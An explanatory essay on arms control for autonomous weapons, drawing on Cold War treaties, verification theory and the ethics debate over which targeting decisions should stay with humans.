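# Arms-control treaties for autonomous algorithms: deciding which decisions stay with humans

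## What arms control is and what changes when the weapon is an algorithm

In arms control, possible enemies agree to limit the weapons they hold or how they use them, to make war less likely or less destructive. Governments developed most arms-control methods during the Cold War for missiles, warheads, tanks and ships. A treaty for autonomous algorithms would apply those methods to software that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It would reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon or fire on a target. States have discussed such rules for weapons since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a treaty.

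### Cooperation between possible enemies

Specialists usually start from the definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They wrote that possible enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither side wants, in keeping down the costs and risks of their arms competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Michael Krepon quotes the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) and calls it the most widely used definition of the term.

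By that definition, arms control doesn't have to reduce the number of weapons. The Hotline Agreement of 1963, for example, only gave Washington and Moscow a direct line of communication. Arms control can also include disarmament, the abolition of weapons, as Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* explains.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, stresses that Schelling and Halperin's 1961 argument found reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where most people had supposed the conflict to be sharpest. This was the bold part of the argument, since even hardened cold warriors could imagine deals with Moscow on some other subjects. The danger of surprise attack provides one such reason to cooperate. Suppose each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, so that whoever fires first gains a great deal. In a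 crisis, a government that wants peace may still attack because it thinks it will otherwise be attacked. Both governments would be safer if both forces were hard to destroy, so each has some reason to want its enemy's missiles to be safe as well as its own.

Autonomous software might start an unwanted war more quickly, which is one reason to think that rivals could agree to limit it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that the speed, autonomy and possible unpredictability of military AI create new ways for conflicts to escalate. This reasoning has limits because, as Jervis points out, aggressive states also cause wars. He credits the arms-control successes of the Gorbachev years more to change inside the Soviet Union than to intellectual ingenuity, which suggests that who governs the negotiating countries matters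 more than how skillfully a treaty is drafted.

Hedley Bull, another early theorist, defined arms control as restraint on the level of armaments, their character, their deployment or their use. In practice the limits fall into five kinds:

- Numbers. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side's deployed strategic nuclear warheads at 1,550, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It expired on 5 February 2026.
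- Bans. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits a whole category of weapon, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, gives the number of parties as 189.
- Places. Article I of the Antarctic Treaty, in the United Nations treaty series, reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits military bases there.
- Conduct. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the US and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, among other things. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement did not touch the size or weaponry of either fleet.
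- Transparency. In the Stockholm accord of 1986, negotiated to ease worries about large military exercises, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted mandatory on-site inspections, which the Stimson Center (1998) counts among the main breakthroughs in their relations.

One treaty often combines several kinds of arms control. New START set both numerical limits and procedures for verification, which is how parties to a treaty check that the others keep it.

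### From sensing to firing

Autonomous algorithms are common in civilian life. A share-trading program, for example, may buy and sell all day without human approval. In a weapon, the software's actions follow a sequence that armed forces call the targeting cycle or the kill chain. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) divides it into finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging a target, and then assessing the effects. A four-step version is enough for most purposes. The system identifies a possible target in its sensor data, selects it for attack and engages it, which means using force against it. Then a person or a program assesses the result.

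Machines already perform parts of this chain. A drone that steers itself between waypoints by satellite navigation does some of the finding without a remote pilot. The dispute is mostly about selecting and engaging, because whoever performs these functions decides to use force. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls them the critical functions. A lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

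Some weapons of this type have existed for years. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area and waits for targets to appear. It selects radar installations by their signals and attacks them without human supervision. Phalanx and Patriot, which defend against incoming missiles and aircraft, can also fire without human input. Sauer recalls that in the early years of the diplomatic talks, some governments tried to classify systems like Phalanx as merely "automatic", which would have kept them out of the discussion.

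The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* describes an autonomous weapon as one that would operate in open, changing surroundings, against a variety of targets, for a long time after someone activates it. An automatic system does something narrower, such as firing back at the source of incoming shells. The distinction has some merit, but autonomy comes in degrees, and the narrower systems already raise some of the same questions.

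A separate set of terms describes the human's role. Suppose a drone patrols a road, using software to recognise rocket launchers on camera. If a human is in the loop, the drone sends a picture of the launcher to its operator and holds fire until the operator approves the strike. If a human is on the loop, the drone signals that it will fire in twenty seconds, and does so unless the operator stops it. If the human is out of the loop, the radio link is off and the drone fires at whatever its software classifies as a launcher.

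These labels show who can intervene, but not how much time or information that person has. An operator who approves a hundred pictures an hour is still "in the loop". The airframe, camera and warhead can be identical in all three cases, and the only difference may be a software setting that a technician could change the night before an attack.

### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons even though they have no treaty of their own. Three of its rules apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide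 on an attack to take all feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

In 2017, governments concluded that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to all weapon systems, including lethal autonomous ones, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the talks. Some argue that existing law can deal with any problem autonomous weapons raise. Others want new prohibitions and duties, partly because IHL places its obligations on states and people, not on programs that select targets.

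States debate lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war. Project Ploughshares treats this as a rare exception, since most bans have come only after a weapon's effects were seen on the battlefield. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, as ThePrint reported in March 2026, so a single government can block a decision. The parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to work on LAWS. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, as well as to states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental organisations.

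Pressure for limits began outside government. Scholars formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and the US Department of Defense issued the first doctrine on autonomy in weapons in 2012, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Autonomy in weapons systems*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, has called for a ban since 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. Later that year the CCW's parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The GGE replaced these meetings and first met in November 2017. Eleven guiding principles followed in 2019, but there was little agreement for several years afterwards. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a report that includes a characterisation of LAWS, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates in a session transcribed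 in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Review Conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

### Limiting a decision instead of an object

Cold War treaties mostly limited objects that the other side could see and count. The nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow relied on shared counting rules, Sauer writes, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe relied on definitions and counts of military hardware. Physical measurements could distinguish weapons that looked alike. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a detector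 that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, because the two missiles had different neutron emissions.

Inspectors have much less evidence to work with when a weapon is autonomous. Sauer argues that almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions, and that nobody can tell by examining it from the outside how far it depends on human input. The program that selects targets may also run on a computer far from the launcher, which makes it hard to say where the weapon begins and ends. Sauer therefore considers the search for a list of criteria that separates LAWS from all other weapons misconceived.

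The technology is also general-purpose. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) compares it to biological agents, because developers can build an autonomous weapon with civilian equipment, and an armed force can use a model made for logistics or surveillance for targeting. A ban on everything that could be used in such a weapon would cover much of the software industry. *AI and Arms Control*, a 2022 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but that rules on specific uses could work. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and that the technology may move on while diplomats are still negotiating.

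So the limit has to apply to who or what makes a decision. Sauer describes the likely rule as a positive obligation to keep human control over the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapons. Such a rule could cover weapons not yet invented, and it would not restrict a drone that only navigates autonomously.

A rule that keeps certain decisions with humans most resembles older limits on conduct. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also told commanders how to behave and did not limit the ships themselves. It seems to have worked fairly well. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But a captain could see when a Soviet ship came too close or pretended to attack, whereas a country under attack from drones can see the drones, and perhaps recover the wreckage, without learning whether an operator approved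 the strike.

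## Choosing what the treaty limits: models from the Cold War

A treaty can limit an object, such as a missile launcher; a capability, such as shooting down missiles; the purpose for which people build something; how they use it; or who makes a decision. The Cold War left a precedent for each, though only a weak one for limiting who decides. The choice largely determines how a rival could obey the treaty and still get what it wanted, and what an inspector would need to see.

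### Objects: the launchers of SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between Washington and Moscow produced two agreements in May 1972. One, an interim agreement usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 land-based silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with ceilings of 710 and 950 on submarine launch tubes. Silos suited a treaty well because satellites could photograph and count them.

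But the agreement did not limit warheads. In 1968 the United States had begun testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. According to a White House letter of June 1972, cited in Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), the 1,710 permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. The superpowers' arsenals eventually passed 10,000 warheads, according to Michael Krepon's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

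The new missiles also made a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead apiece. An attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so it gains nothing. With ten warheads apiece, the attacker can fire 20 missiles, aim two warheads at every enemy silo and keep 80 missiles in reserve. Both sides could therefore comply fully with the launcher limit and still become more afraid of each other.

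Gerard Smith, the director of the US arms control agency, had predicted this in 1969, when he warned colleagues that by leaving some weapons free "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Henry Kissinger, who was then President Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought the matter through more carefully. Krepon rejects this excuse. He argues that everyone involved knew what would follow, and that monitors could have checked a ban on flight tests from outside the other country. He thinks hard-liners in both capitals wanted to keep their freedom of action. Kieninger reports that Kissinger told senators in 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had the advantage.

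So the gap in SALT I was at least partly deliberate. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that governments have used negotiations to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once. A loophole may be one party's reason for signing. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger whom Krepon quotes, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in SALT I, but doubted that Nixon could have persuaded both the Pentagon and Moscow to accept a ban.

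For algorithms, the nearest equivalent would be a cap on armed drones. An army could stay within its quota and load each drone with software that attacks ten targets without human approval. A cap on the computing power used to train an AI model has a similar weakness. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that more efficient training could let a developer stay below the cap and still produce the model it was meant to prevent. Some models also gain new abilities from extra computation while they are running, without any new training.

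### Capabilities: the ABM Treaty and its future weapons

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each side 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, it also banned the testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. In a congressional briefing quoted by the National Security Archive, Kissinger argued that the treaty's limit on defences would also weaken the incentive to build more offensive missiles.

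The negotiators knew that lasers or some other invention might replace interceptor rockets. They therefore defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. In a supplement called Agreed Statement D, they added that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them.

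This wording led to a dispute over space-based lasers, which the Reagan administration wanted to develop under its Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme. In October 1985 the administration announced a new, broad interpretation of the treaty, under which the ban on space-based systems covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972. Agreed Statement D alone governed anything newer, so either side could develop and test a laser in space and needed the other's agreement only to deploy it. Under the narrow interpretation, the three components were just examples, so the ban on developing and testing space-based systems applied to lasers as well as rockets. Agreed Statement D dealt with new technology at the fixed land sites that the treaty permitted.

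The narrow reading seems better, since a closed list would hardly need the word "currently". Smith, who had led the American negotiators, defended it, as did Senator Sam Nunn after reviewing the negotiating record in 1987. The Reagan administration insisted the broad reading was legally correct but said its programme would keep to the narrow one for the time being. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

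A treaty on algorithms could copy the functional definition and prohibit any weapon system that can select and engage targets without human intervention, whatever technique its software uses. An army could not escape this rule, as it could a drone quota, by putting more autonomy into fewer machines. But illustrating the definition with today's components, such as a camera, an image classifier and a fire-control program, would invite a repeat of the 1985 argument as soon as someone built a weapon around a different kind of model. The text should state whether the list is open-ended and whether the ban on future methods begins at development, testing or deployment, rather than leave these questions for later discussion.

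Software creates a further problem for limits on capability. Many remotely operated drones could attack on their own after an update, so a ban on every drone with that potential would cover weapons that armies already own and do not want to give up. If the ban covered only drones with the software already installed, an army could break it with a single update.

### Purposes: the Biological Weapons Convention

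Negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention faced the same problem, because the organisms in a weapon may also be the raw material of a vaccine. The convention prohibits agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. One advantage of this rule over a list of forbidden microbes is that it covers organisms unknown in 1972 without any amendment.

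The Biological Weapons Convention is weak because inspectors cannot see a purpose, and a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. The convention also has no standing system of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments negotiated for years over a protocol on inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and adds that the technology made those disputes harder to resolve.

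An equivalent rule would ban developing software for the purpose of attacking people without human approval. Its main attraction is that it would leave navigation, medical imaging and driver assistance alone. But evidence of purpose would be hard to find. The part of a car's software that recognises pedestrians could also serve as part of a weapon's target profile, the set of sensor characteristics the weapon uses to identify a target. The difference is what the software is connected to, and a laboratory can plausibly say it has not connected the software to anything yet. A ban by purpose makes clear what is wrong and may discourage companies and scientists from working on such software, but it would do little to reassure a rival that expects cheating.

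### Conduct and decisions

The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 needed no inspectors. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the White House and the Kremlin had taken hours to arrive, and both governments wanted a faster way to explain themselves. They used the line in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Autonomous weapons would give them another reason to communicate quickly. A government whose autonomous patrol boat had malfunctioned could tell its rival at once that nobody had ordered an attack. The message might be a lie, but even an honest government has no good way to send it without an existing channel.

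The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further and regulated behaviour. Besides the ban on simulated attacks, it required warships to keep clear of one another, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close by, and not to shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. It needed no inspectors either, since crews could see violations for themselves.

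Encounters between uncrewed vessels or aircraft also need rules, and a similar code might work. In March 2023, according to the US military, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller, and the drone's remote operators had to bring it down in the water. An autonomous aircraft in the same position would have to react by itself, in a way its programmers had chosen months earlier.

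Most of the 1972 rules would transfer easily to uncrewed craft. A code could set minimum distances, forbid mock attacks, and require the craft to broadcast their identity and a contact for their operators. It could also forbid them to open fire on their own in response to a collision or a radar lock, so that an accident could not lead to a battle unless a person decided to fire. Radar tracks and recordings would show whether a vessel had kept its distance, but not whether a person had made the decision to fire. Annual meetings might matter more than they did under the 1972 rules, because the same software fault can recur on every vessel in a fleet until someone corrects it.

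Such a code would leave each side free to build whatever it liked. Fujimoto and Benz class such agreements as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed reductions. They suspect it may be too early for full AI arms control, since countries are still working out what they want from the technology. Countries could agree on a code of conduct before they have worked that out.

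The Cold War offers only a weak model for limiting the decision itself. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons, but each judged for itself what those safeguards should be. A treaty that reserved certain decisions for humans would be more demanding. It would apply whatever machine was used, so a state could not avoid it by switching from drones to missiles. But a state could still evade the treaty by making human approval a formality, and its rivals might never find out.

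### Inspection and secrecy

Whatever the treaty limits, each party will want to know that the others are complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) asks why rivals so often fail to reach a deal that gives them this assurance. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should prefer a deal that preserves their relative position for less money. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is fear of secret cheating, but a government could remove that fear by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman answer that inspections reveal more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

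They express this in a model in which one state may arm and the other watches. The first state will refrain from cheating in secret if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda G$$

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, where *k* is the cost of trying to arm, *λ* is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and *G* is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished. The left-hand side is what a cheater stands to lose, where *S* is the value that the deal saves for both sides together, *τ* is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *δ*, a number below one, discounts the future.

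Monitoring therefore has to reach some minimum level. It also has a maximum, because a side that learns too much about the other would do better to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two sides cannot make a deal that both would keep.

The history fits this fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build in open dockyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared, with reason, that visits to his palaces would help the United States overthrow him. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success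 of SALT I a few years later to better satellites, which removed the need for inspectors.

Governments have also avoided verification problems by changing what a treaty limits. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. As Daley recounts, the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

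In this model, software that lets a drone fire without approval is hard to limit by treaty. An army can install it overnight at almost no cost, so *k* is tiny and *λ* is high, while *τ* is close to zero unless the owner cooperates. The model also assumes that the rival finds out once an attempt to arm has succeeded. That is reasonable for a nuclear weapon, which a government usually wants others to know about, but autonomous targeting could stay hidden until a war, or even through one. To detect it more reliably, inspectors would have to read the targeting software, which would show them what the weapon looks for and how to fool it. Coe and Vaynman themselves expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance.

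According to later research, which Daley applies to AI, arms control works best when observers can distinguish the military form of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is not deeply integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo meets both conditions because it is easy to recognize and has only one use. Spacecraft became harder to limit as they became more useful. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle because a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. The United States refused, and the talks produced no treaty.

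Most military AI fails on both counts because it looks like civilian AI and is spreading through logistics, intelligence and communications as well as weapons. An inspector who examined one system might therefore learn about many others. The large computing clusters that train the most advanced models are a partial exception because they are physical installations that draw a lot of power and depend on a concentrated chip industry.

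Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful still about the most extreme case, a state project to build superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have little connection with the rest of the economy. This may be right for a dedicated government programme in its own buildings. But Daley notes that a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and military programmes, in which case the separation disappears.

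Technology might ease the trade-off. Sensors helped under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because they could pick out a banned missile without exposing the details of permitted ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that might do something similar for AI chips, but says that many have yet to be built or stress-tested. It also limits its proposals to computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips, while a drone's targeting program can run on far less.

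### How far the comparison holds

There is still a reasonable case for learning from the Cold War. Fujimoto and Benz choose nuclear arms control as their model because the stakes are comparable and it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks that both could trust. Matthijs Maas, in a 2019 article on whether arms control for military AI is viable, also drew on the nuclear record to argue that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can start preparing for a treaty before governments are ready. *AI and Arms Control*, the 2022 report by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, likewise uses past successes and failures to judge which uses of AI states could realistically restrict.

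One of the sceptics' two objections is that Cold War arms control was never as good as its admirers believe. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington tends to protect the negotiating process, so it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. It also argues that hostile governments will not give up capabilities they consider critical to their goals. SALT I gives this some support, since neither side gave up the weapon it most wanted.

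The other objection is that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that matter for arms control. Fujimoto and Benz concede that nuclear verification depended on physical measurements that trained experts could repeat, and that AI has nothing equivalent. Daley accepts the Cold War as a source of methods but doubts that we can learn much from it about motives. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and would remain vulnerable. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has much less reason to accept limits on AI.

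This second objection applies more strongly to limits on AI development than to rules for weapons. A government can worry about two patrol boats firing on each other by mistake without believing in a permanent lead. Among the Cold War models, modest agreements about conduct therefore apply best and numerical ceilings worst.

Even the original ceilings have gone. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces. In September 2025 it offered to observe the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government sent no formal answer. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that when the treaty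 expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons. Asked about a temporary arrangement, the White House press secretary replied "not to my knowledge", according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to work on a successor treaty, but predicts that both will deploy more weapons in the meantime. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, points out that both sides also lost the treaty's information exchanges and its regular forum for raising problems. Some rules of conduct proved more durable. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

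### Signs of a badly chosen limit

When a treaty limits the wrong things, the problem usually appears first in what it did not limit. Within two years of SALT I, negotiators were trying to fix such a gap. The framework for SALT II set a ceiling of 1,320 on each side's multiple-warhead systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Leaders signed SALT II in 1979, but in January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it. Adding a missing limit becomes very hard once armies have built a weapon and planned around it.

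A treaty could allow each state 500 drones that can fire without human approval. One army could then claim to have none because an operator approves every strike, even if that operator approves several hundred an hour. A second could say that its thousands of loitering munitions are missiles, not drones. A third could be accused of switching its drones to autonomous fire during a battle, and photographs, wreckage and radar tracks could not show whether it had. All three may be complying with the treaty, yet civilians in the areas where the drones operate would be no safer than before.

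Each of these failures was foreseeable from the treaty's text. Before a treaty is signed, its drafters can ask a team of officers and programmers to plan how to win a war while obeying every word of it. If the plan includes the weapon the treaty was supposed to prevent, the treaty limits the wrong thing.

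## Choosing which decisions to reserve for humans

A treaty that limits who decides has to name the decisions. Armed forces make thousands of them a day, from setting a drone's altitude to ordering an invasion, and nobody wants a person to make every one. Six tests can help drafters choose:

- Reversibility. A commander can call back a drone that has flown to the wrong village, but nobody can undo a killing.
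- Scale. A mistake could harm a very large number of people.
- Judgement. The decision depends on a legal or moral assessment, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
- Accountability. Someone must be able to explain the decision afterwards and, if it was a crime, stand trial for it.
- Escalation. The decision could start a war or spread one to another country.
- Human contribution. A person would have the time and information to improve the decision.

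The reversibility test favours human approval mainly when waiting adds little risk, as when soldiers have watched a suspect's house for a week and could watch it for another day. If a ship's crew waits for certainty about an incoming missile, the delay may also cause harm that nobody can undo. The human contribution test can override all the others, because a person with half a second to make a decision may add nothing to it, however irreversible or enormous the decision is.

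### Two grounds for reserving a decision

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, distinguished the objection that machines make certain decisions badly from the objection that machines should not make them however well they perform. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, calls the first an empirical question and the second a moral one.

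Whether better software justifies ending a treaty rule depends on why the parties reserved the decision for humans. Suppose a treaty reserves decisions to attack people for humans because software misidentifies too many targets. If a new model makes half as many mistakes as trained soldiers, its owner can fairly ask for the rule to lapse, and may add that the rule now causes more deaths. But if the parties agreed that no machine should choose whom to kill, the new model's accuracy is no reason to end the rule.

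The judgement test belongs mostly to the first ground. Heyns doubted that a robot could tell whether a soldier was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality seemed even harder for a robot to judge, because the value of a target changes during a battle and military lawyers explain the rule through ideas such as good faith and the reasonable commander. Asaro adds the problem of civilians who join in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidelines, they lose their protection only if their actions are likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. These conditions can be hard to assess. For example, a man digging beside a road at night could be laying a mine or mending a pipe.

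Much of this evidence is old. Software recognises objects and interprets scenes far better than it did in 2013, and Asaro's statement that no known system could weigh contradictory readings of a law was easier to defend in 2012 than it is now. If drafters reserved decisions for humans only because machines made them badly, they would have to keep revising the treaty as machines improved.

### Arkin's case for the machines

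The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He gave six reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may have better sensors than a human, it feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin says this probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers could also report any crimes they recorded, which might discourage some crimes.

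His evidence about humans came from a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's Office. About 10 percent reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

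These figures show that soldiers often behave badly, but not that machines would behave better. Arkin's system included an "ethical governor", software meant to block any attack that the law forbids. He had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he listed telling combatants from civilians among the problems still to solve.

Several of the advantages Arkin claims for autonomous weapons come from taking the soldier out of danger, which a remote-controlled drone does too. Its operator can hold fire without risking death and can use the same sensors. So the fairest comparison is between an autonomous weapon and a person helped by good software, and Asaro would spend the research money on the second. Arkin answers that abuses happen even when a human operator directly controls a drone.

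Heyns accepted part of Arkin's case, that a frightened soldier may shoot an unknown figure at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if someone fired at it. But he warned against judging machines by the legal minimum for soldiers, because some soldiers exceed it by showing mercy. He added that soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and he doubted that a robot could recognise one.

*Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (Arkin, 2013) argues that if the machines did turn out better, there might be a moral duty to use them, and compares this to the duty that Human Rights Watch saw to use precision-guided weapons in cities. Arkin also thinks a ban would be unenforceable, citing a pope's 1139 ban on the crossbow. Yet he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and wants to confine it at first to narrow tasks, such as guarding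 a perimeter. His argument therefore gives little support to using autonomous weapons widely now.

### Who answers for a death

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its software had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft has no pilot.

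It may be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. If the system also learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does, and Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Holding the commanding officer responsible seems more reasonable, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will go astray. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it becomes to punish the officer for its choices. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people take seriously. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

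Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because no one could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause, a problem known as the responsibility gap. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to bear responsibility themselves.

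Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use that comparison to argue against him. They think Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and the other adults who armed its child soldiers and sent them out are clearly responsible for the children's killings. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligence, and they think the same applies to a robot.

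Simpson and Müller admit a smaller gap in blame. Engineers build a bridge to withstand specified loads and weather. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, people may die without anyone having done wrong. Simpson and Müller want governments to set a similar tolerance level for robots, meaning the reliability a system must reach, and then ask whether the remaining risk falls fairly on the people exposed to it. Fairness is harder to show for a weapon than for a bridge, because drivers benefit from the bridge, while villagers underneath an enemy's drone usually get nothing in return for the risk.

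In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose another solution, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever the machines do. This answers much of Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment, since the person volunteered. But Sparrow also thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died, and a general who had accepted the blame for ten thousand drones could rarely tell them.

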